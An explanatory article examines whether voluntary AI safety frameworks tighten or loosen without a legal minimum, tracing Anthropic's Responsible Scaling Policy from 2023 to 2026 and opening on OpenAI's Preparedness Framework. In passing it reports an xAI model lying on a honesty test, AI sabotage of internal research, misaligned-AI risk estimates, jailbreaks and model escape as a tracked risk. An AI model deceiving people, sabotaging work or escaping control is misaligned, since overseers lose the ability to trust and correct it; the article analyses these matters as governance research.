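# Do voluntary AI safety commitments tighten or loosen when no regulator sets a minimum?

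## What it means for a voluntary commitment to tighten or loosen

In AI safety, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to add safeguards as those abilities grow and, in some cases, to stop work if the safeguards are not ready. Many of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

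METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all twelve policies said how they would be updated.

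Those updates matter because the companies have mostly not faced a legal minimum, a level of safety that the law requires whatever a company's own policy says. Without one, a company can change its commitments without anyone else's consent. Over several revisions, the changes may go mostly in one direction and prove hard to reverse. This pattern is a ratchet, upward if the commitments tighten and downward if they loosen. A single revision doesn't count as a ratchet, and neither does a series of loosenings that the company later reverses.

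### If a model can do X

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it will have safeguards in place that stop customers from getting that help.

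In an if-then commitment, the "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these commitments as a key part of the frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds in December 2025, but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

A usable threshold depends on several details, and a later version of a commitment can tighten or loosen it by changing any of them. In the Carnegie Endowment piece's example, a model crosses the threshold when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of making a weapon, for instance above 10 percent. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Developers can't test this directly without making the weapon, so they use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. They may also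 leave a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests show a model is approaching the threshold.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. Stopping deployment is the smaller sacrifice, because the developer can keep training the model. In December 2025 nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Some of these conditions left the company an option other than halting. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 text, for example, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

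### Six features on which versions differ

Two versions of a commitment can differ by hundreds of words and still require the same things of the company. For example, renumbering the capability levels changes nothing if their scope and force stay the same. Most of the changes that matter are changes to six features.

The trigger is the threshold at which a commitment requires safeguards. It tightens if the commitment requires them at a lower level of model ability, or at an earlier sign of that ability.

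The safeguard is what the developer must then have in place, and the wording determines whether the company must achieve a result or only make an effort. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it committed not to deploy a model at its third safety level if world-class testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with a commitment merely to run the tests. The choice of verb also affects how much a commitment requires. *Silent Revision* (2026), which classifies the changes developers have made to their frameworks, gives an example involving a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The wording changed from "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

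How tight a commitment is also depends on the conditions under which it lapses. A unilateral commitment is one that a company says it will keep whatever its rivals do. A competitor clause allows or requires the company to change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. The Carnegie Endowment piece suggested "escape clauses" of this kind for early commitments, so that a careful developer would not have to hold back while a careless one overtook it. Adding such a clause may be a sensible trade-off, but it loosens the commitment even if the company never uses it.

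A commitment may cover every model the company builds or only those it sells to the public, and it may or may not cover smaller or retrained versions of those models. Outside checking is the role the commitment gives to an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company that examines its models, safeguards or compliance. Between February and August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, replaced its commitment to external red-team testing of its safeguards, and *Silent Revision* found no account of the change.

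The last feature is the procedure for changing the text, which sets who must approve a revision and whether the company must list its changes and give reasons. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic required board approval for changes, after consultation with the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. A weak procedure makes the other five features easier to change.

A single revision can tighten a commitment on some of these features and loosen it on others. Suppose a developer replaces version 1 of its biological-weapons commitment with version 2.

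| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen | The model can guide a novice through any one of the hardest steps | Tighter |
| Safeguard required | Filters that paid testers fail to defeat in 200 hours | The same filters | None |
| Conditions attached | None | The developer may remove the filters if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Looser |
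| Models covered | Every model it releases | Flagship models only | Looser |
| Outside checking | None | An external evaluator repeats the tests and publishes the results | Tighter |
| Procedure for changes | Board vote | Board vote | None |

Suppose the developer releases two flagship models and eight smaller ones in a year. Both flagships can guide a novice through one of the hardest steps, but only one can manage every step. One small model can also manage every step, because a team trained it further on biology papers. The other seven can do neither. Under version 1, the developer puts the filters on the stronger flagship and the biology model. Under version 2, it puts them on both flagships and releases the biology model without them.

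The company could truthfully call version 2 stricter while a critic truthfully called it weaker, depending on what each measured. The number of models with filters is still two. Among the models that can manage every step, coverage has fallen from two out of two to one out of two. Outsiders have a much better chance of learning whether the filters work. But if a rival releases a comparable model with no filters, version 2 permits the developer to remove its own from both flagships.

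A new version of a commitment is simply "weaker" if it is looser on at least one feature and tighter on none. If it is looser on some features and tighter on others, anyone who calls it weaker has to name the feature ("weaker on conditions") or argue that one change outweighs the rest. A broad competitor clause could well outweigh the rest, because a company that invokes it may no longer be bound by anything else in the commitment.

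### Breaking a promise, rewriting it and changing practice

A company breaks a commitment when it violates the text in force at the time. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so even one of the clearest cases became a dispute over which models the rule covered.

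Google had a less clear-cut dispute in February 2026. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told Gallagher, whose group tracks such cases, that the older model's evaluations applied to the update, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. No independent body was responsible for settling the dispute.

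A company that rewrites a commitment by following its own procedure for changes does not breach it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported this as a company loosening its core safety principle under competition. That describes the direction fairly, but "ditches" can also suggest a breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic (2023) wrote in version 1.0 that the framework "will evolve over time".

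The charge of breach therefore looks weak, judging by the policy's text. But the complaint that many people had relied on the policy as something firmer still stands. The same post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

A company can rewrite a commitment without loosening it, or even changing its substance. When Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 in April, it said its two edits clarified the language without significantly changing the policy. A company's description of its own edits is not enough to establish this, so the two texts need to be compared feature by feature.

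A developer's practice can also change while the text of its commitment stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders have trouble telling adaptation from weakening.

A company can show restraint without being committed to it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause from the policy. The pause is evidence of restraint, but it does not by itself restore the commitment, because the company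 can resume releases without breaking a promise.

### How much law is missing

The absence of a legal minimum is a matter of degree. A government may have no rules on the subject, or it may require developers to publish a framework, to publish one and follow it, or to meet a standard that someone else wrote. Only the last is a legal minimum in the full sense. Gallagher notes that state and European rules now require companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but let the companies decide what the frameworks say. A company can therefore be penalized for breaching its framework even though it remains largely free to rewrite it.

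### Two predictions

Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would change how other companies behaved. It reasoned that a developer that may not train or release its next model until the safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to get them ready. If all the leading developers adopt the same rule, whoever solves the safety problems first also gets ahead in the market, so competition rewards safety work. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called this a "race to the top" and made it conditional on the policy becoming a standard across the leading developers. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, extended the hope to governments, with companies and countries building on each other's ideas.

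There are three hopes for voluntary commitments: that other companies will publish frameworks, that the terms will get stricter, and that laws will eventually adopt them. Some can come true without the others. Anthropic (2026) counted the early adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success, along with the first laws requiring frameworks. It counted the hoped-for consensus about risks as largely a failure and said that government action on AI safety had moved slowly. Duffy and Eadicicco read the company as suggesting that the race to the top had not happened. Both accounts can be right, because companies can publish more frameworks while loosening the terms, so the number of published frameworks is little evidence of whether the terms are getting stricter.

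Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a much bleaker forecast in July 2024, writing that responsible scaling policies "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

Hermle and Leicht argued that staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and big investors can pay for, and that those backers expect a return. A developer that lets safety promises get in the way risks losing its funding and then its place at the frontier, so even a company founded for safety ends up acting like a profit-maximiser. Nobody outside the company can compel it to keep its safety policy, and Hermle and Leicht doubted that public pressure would be enough. They pointed to Meta, which had no such policy at the time and seemed to suffer neither serious scrutiny nor commercial harm. This was weak evidence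 because it covered one company over a short period, and Meta has since published a framework.

They acknowledged that safety and profit often coincide, since customers want reliable products. Dropping a promise is also harder than "easily" suggests. A company may look untrustworthy to its staff, customers and regulators. It has built teams and routines around the old rules, and if it used its safety practices to win customers or investors, it may face claims that it misled them. These obstacles may not save a commitment, but they might lead a company to weaken the text gradually instead of abandoning it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this milder prediction that commitments will come under pressure to erode over time, because rivals can spend less on safety.

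Early supporters of these policies did not expect promises alone to be enough either. The Carnegie Endowment piece warned that voluntary promises would not restrain companies permanently once enough money was at stake, and that regulation would have to follow. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written by an advocate who was helping to refine the idea, denied that voluntary adoption was a substitute for regulation. The remaining disagreement is about whether the promises would last long enough, and spread widely enough, to be useful before the law caught up.

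A company shows very little by keeping a promise when it is convenient. The informative cases are those where a model approaches a threshold, the safeguard is expensive and a rival is close behind. If Hermle and Leicht are right, loosening should be most common in these cases, especially in pause commitments and the conditions attached to them. Anthropic's original hope implies that rivals would respond to a stricter policy by tightening their own, even in these cases.

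## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first four covered 29 months. The other five appeared in under five months, beginning with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good place to look for commitments tightening or loosening over time, because it is the oldest of the safety frameworks and comes from the company that spoke most openly of a race to the top. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog that goes back to the first version. The table sorts the main changes by the six features on which versions can differ.

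| Feature | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Direction since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself; new thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes | The threshold for automating entry-level AI research disappears; the threshold for dramatic acceleration changes twice | Mixed at first, mostly looser in 2026 |
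| Safeguard required | Goals replace lists of controls; the security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Existing protections stay; stronger future security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Looser |
| Conditions attached | The default is to stop until safeguards are ready | The default is to continue; promises to delay depend on where rivals stand | Looser |
| Models covered | Internal use and trusted users may have different safeguards | Risk Reports cover released models and the riskiest internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication | Mixed |
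| Outside checking | Outside experts give input on assessments | Outside review becomes compulsory in some cases, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand it | Tighter |
| Procedure for changes | The Board need not approve each test in advance | The Board still approves revisions after consulting the Trust | Little change |

The policy has loosened mainly in what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model, and tightened mainly in what the company must disclose and who gets to see it.

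### A deadline missed by three days

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and intended for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do. The company had to run comprehensive tests every three months to find out when a model needed the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October, extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. A fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would also require a new round. The company said that the three-month interval had led teams to put frequency over quality, and that the delay had improved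 the late round.

That is plausible for a young science. A one-week extension would have covered a three-day delay, but Anthropic added three months to the interval. A model can improve more between rounds when the interval is longer.

The same review listed three more shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, arguably without making the required policy update. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 called for between current models and a threshold. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

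Anthropic responded to the weak test techniques by changing its practice and tracking such gaps. For the other three lapses, it changed the rule and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic alone decided whether the rule or the practice was at fault, which is a problem even though a company should probably change a rule it finds unworkable. Outsiders know about the lapses, however, because Anthropic published them.

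Version 2.0 also changed how the company decides that a model is safe enough. It replaced version 1.0's tests, which the company had specified in advance, with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still well short of each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is stricter in principle, but it also removes a fixed test whose result an outsider could check.

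Under the 2023 policy, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic later weakened this threshold to a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability warranted ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

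Version 2.1, in March 2025, also tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating research. But it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. That promise would have forced the company to decide what counted as too dangerous before a model came close to it. Anthropic kept only a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

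### Security against insiders

ASL-3 includes a security standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In version 2.2, effective 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

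Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3, on 22 May, eight days after narrowing the ASL-3 standard. It had planned for this level since 2023.

Anthropic explained why model theft was a lesser concern for each of the threats that ASL-3 addresses. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the model. For automated AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

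These arguments are reasonable, but they would have been just as reasonable a year earlier. The timing also fits another explanation, that Anthropic was about to need a standard it could not yet meet. Anthropic did not have to show anyone outside the company which explanation was true.

### The end of the pause commitment

On its first page, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The same sentence appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

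Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces an earlier commitment with two lists. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and the second contains more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the second list unilaterally. It still promises to delay, but only in situations that depend on its rivals, such as when it has a clear lead.

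Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless developers set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world may then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

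Anthropic also cited two disappointments as part of its case. First, its tests had been inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, Anthropic had expected governments to help with the safeguards that no company could manage alone, but the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

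The collective action argument supports an exception for the case it describes, but it less clearly supports removing the rule. Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and added an exception for when a careless rival caught up. Instead, it reversed the default. Version 2.2 required the company to stop unless its safeguards were ready, while version 3.0 allows it to continue unless strong evidence about its rivals obliges it to wait. In Anthropic's defence, keeping a promise it expected to abandon at the first hard case would have misled people more than openly withdrawing it did.

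Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, gave another reason in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces the company to halt, or to build security that nobody yet knows how to build, its employees have a perverse incentive not to declare it.

Such an incentive had considerable room to influence Anthropic's risk assessments in the weeks before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the company's February Risk Report, found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because its models had maxed out most of the autonomy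 tests. An incentive can sway employees' opinions more easily than a test score, even if everyone answers honestly.

Despite this incentive, Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 without being sure that its model needed it, and later said that the safeguards had come at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for the higher levels, where one company might be unable to implement the safeguards alone. Besides removing the consequences of a declaration, another remedy is to have someone outside the company make it. Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best in the long run for third parties to decide whose safety arguments were adequate.

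Some critics replied that people had told them the policy bound the company. The Board could always change the policy, but the critics had read it much as Anthropic described it. Anthropic called it a public commitment in three consecutive versions, and wrote in version 3.0 that its earlier policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes it a unilateral commitment. The dispute is about how much notice and justification a company owes to people who relied on a promise it had reserved the right to change. The policy set no notice period and did not require the company to consult anyone outside its own governance bodies.

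Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but later became more positive. Much in the text could support that change. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The pause commitment would then have remained in writing but lost its force. Anthropic's withdrawal of the commitment was at least visible, and it came with new reporting duties.

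### Pausing without a promise to pause

In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases the policy did not cover. By version 3.4, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. A company is already free to pause, so the statement offers reassurance but adds very little obligation.

Anthropic did then pause some training. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause came in a year of serious hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

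For a few weeks, Anthropic exercised more restraint than its written policy required, which counts against the expectation that its restraint would end once it dropped the promise. But Anthropic chose which training to stop and when to restart it, and it had not told outsiders in advance what would lead it to do either. The old commitment was meant to give them that notice.

### Future security becomes a recommendation

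Because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, it also had to say what would happen to the stronger safeguards that the old policy reserved for later models. It moved most of them to the industry list.

The clearest case is security. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for developers whose models could help a well-resourced team produce novel biological weapons. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats.

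The gap between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is wider for models that automate AI research. The recommendation is that even a malicious insider with full access, including the chief executive, should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. Under its own plan, Anthropic would fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats and suspicious behaviour, assess its models' alignment, and improve its search for jailbreaks. Anthropic had excluded insiders from ASL-3 a year earlier and now plans to monitor them, but it only recommends the standard that would stop them.

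This change did loosen the policy, though by less than it may seem. Anthropic had never finished defining ASL-4 and above, so its obligations under the old policy were partly undefined. Version 3.0 describes adequate protection in more detail but no longer requires the company to provide it. Anthropic defended the change by citing RAND's view that SL5, the top level, is currently not possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for withdrawing a promise about SL4.

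### Reports, goals and a trust

Version 3.0 also added duties that no earlier version contained. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report sets out the evidence on each major threat, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

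The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, ordinarily approve a report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals impose the same risks anyway, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This extra approval is one of the stricter provisions in the new text, and it adds a check on the argument behind the rewrite.

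The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. No model triggered this requirement in February 2026, although Anthropic was already running trial reviews.

Version 3.2, two months later, gave the Trust more say. The Trust must now approve outside reviewers, whereas before Anthropic only had to consult it. It can also demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when the policy doesn't require one, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. But Anthropic still only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself, so the Trust could not veto a rewrite like version 3.0.

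Some of these additions have since changed. Version 3.0 called for all staff with regular clearance to see the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. A report may now also describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Another change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

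The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade itself publicly and to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the outcome of one goal. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had only moderate confidence of success. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This is better than critics of non-binding targets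 might expect, because the goal was concrete, dated and uncertain, and Anthropic met it early. However, Anthropic assessed the result itself, as the original goal had provided.

### What counts as automating AI research

While it added these duties, Anthropic kept changing the threshold for when the most serious of them apply. AI meets the threshold if it automates AI research or speeds it up dramatically. At that point AI systems could begin to improve their successors, and every other danger could arrive faster.

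Version 2.1 had an early trigger, the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and a later one, dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 dropped the early trigger two weeks after Anthropic said it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had met it. Anthropic would consider the later trigger met when a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.0 also kept a separate entry for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings. This entry partly replaced the early trigger, which had required Anthropic to explain how it was containing misaligned models once the trigger was crossed.

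Readers then asked what doubling meant. It could mean that researchers get twice as much done, or that AI improves twice as fast. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the speed of improvement and called the edit a clarification. For anyone who had read it the other way, the threshold rose, because doubling what researchers get done doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

Version 3.4 gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If the company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold.

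The July text sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely if the trend continues. The normal rate is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

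This excludes a case that might worry people. Suppose a shortage of new computing power would have halved the rate of progress this year, but AI tools kept it at its usual speed. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, and it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

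The July version defines acceleration more narrowly, but it lets the company act on what it expects without waiting for the data.

Version 3.3 also made the biological threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February, a model had to give significant help to people making weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since May, it has had to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which requires more ability, but the harm need only be comparable to the pandemic. The revision is therefore hard to call simply weaker or stronger.

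### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, within the six months allowed. The *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including the new thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Anthropic was therefore measuring itself against definitions it had revised in the same period, and it had revised the one for AI research only five weeks before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more specific ones. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but did not change its conclusions.

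The report did contain bad news about the company. According to a reader's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had maxed out the best task-based tests.

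The company had promised to keep the filters and other safeguards at least as strong as before. The gap shows that a safeguard can fail while the written commitment to it remains in place. Without the new reporting duty, outsiders might not have learned of the gap.

METR's reviewers examined the automated R&D section most closely, with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

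The disagreement was over a small difference in the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had reported that leading indicators put it at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. "Plausibly crossed" was therefore a judgement about uncertainty, not a finding that the company had hidden a clear breach.

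On the same day, METR published a wider study based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

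The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. Anthropic had complained in February that its capability thresholds were ambiguous in practice, and this threshold proved just as hard to apply, even though it included a number and outside experts examined the data.

Much of the acceleration came from models Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A policy that covered only released models would have missed part of the evidence, so the duty to report on risky internal models proved useful within months. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the new findings and the policy that the company had already passed the threshold.

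Readers of the public documents cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That was a much lighter review of another part of the report, and the reviewers worked only from the report's internal version.

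### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic answered in the documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day before the filing, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was not certain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

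This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. Declaring a threshold met no longer obliges Anthropic to stop, and the company made the declaration early, based on a forecast. Two other facts could also explain it: METR had just published its view, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks that its investors might care about. The listing raised more than $81 billion nine days later, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). No law on AI safety required Anthropic to declare the threshold met, but securities law may well have affected when and where it did.

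Whatever prompted it, the declaration counts against the harshest reading of the July revision, that Anthropic narrowed the threshold to avoid reaching it. The company declared the threshold reached about four months later, and it relied on the words "or expect", which it could have left out.

The consequences are modest and partly unclear. Under version 2.2, reaching dramatic acceleration would have called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy without them. Under version 3.4, it must pursue its own list of measures. Of these, it had launched the security research by April and met its jailbreak-finding goal in October, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay apply only if there is a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold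 met but has not named a model that crosses it. It removed from the filing an earlier statement that no current model did, and said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Version 3.4 was apparently still in force on 12 November, when the latest dated entry on the policy page was the August Risk Report. IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* that the prospectus discusses possible updates to the policy to keep humans in control of developing frontier models. Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and described the steps the company had taken towards them on its own (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause in general releases that he announced on 30 November was also voluntary.

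## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its safety framework much less often than Anthropic has revised its own. It published a beta version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it would change the framework again, but it had apparently not published a third version by the start of December.

OpenAI's conduct changed far more than the framework's text. Between July and November 2026, the company twice paused training on its strongest models, held back a new model and brought in outside assessors. Most of these measures appear only in blog posts, so OpenAI could drop them without revising the framework.

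### What the four risk levels blocked

OpenAI hoped to assess catastrophic risk more scientifically, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, escape or do AI research on its own. The company scored each model Low, Medium, High or Critical on each.

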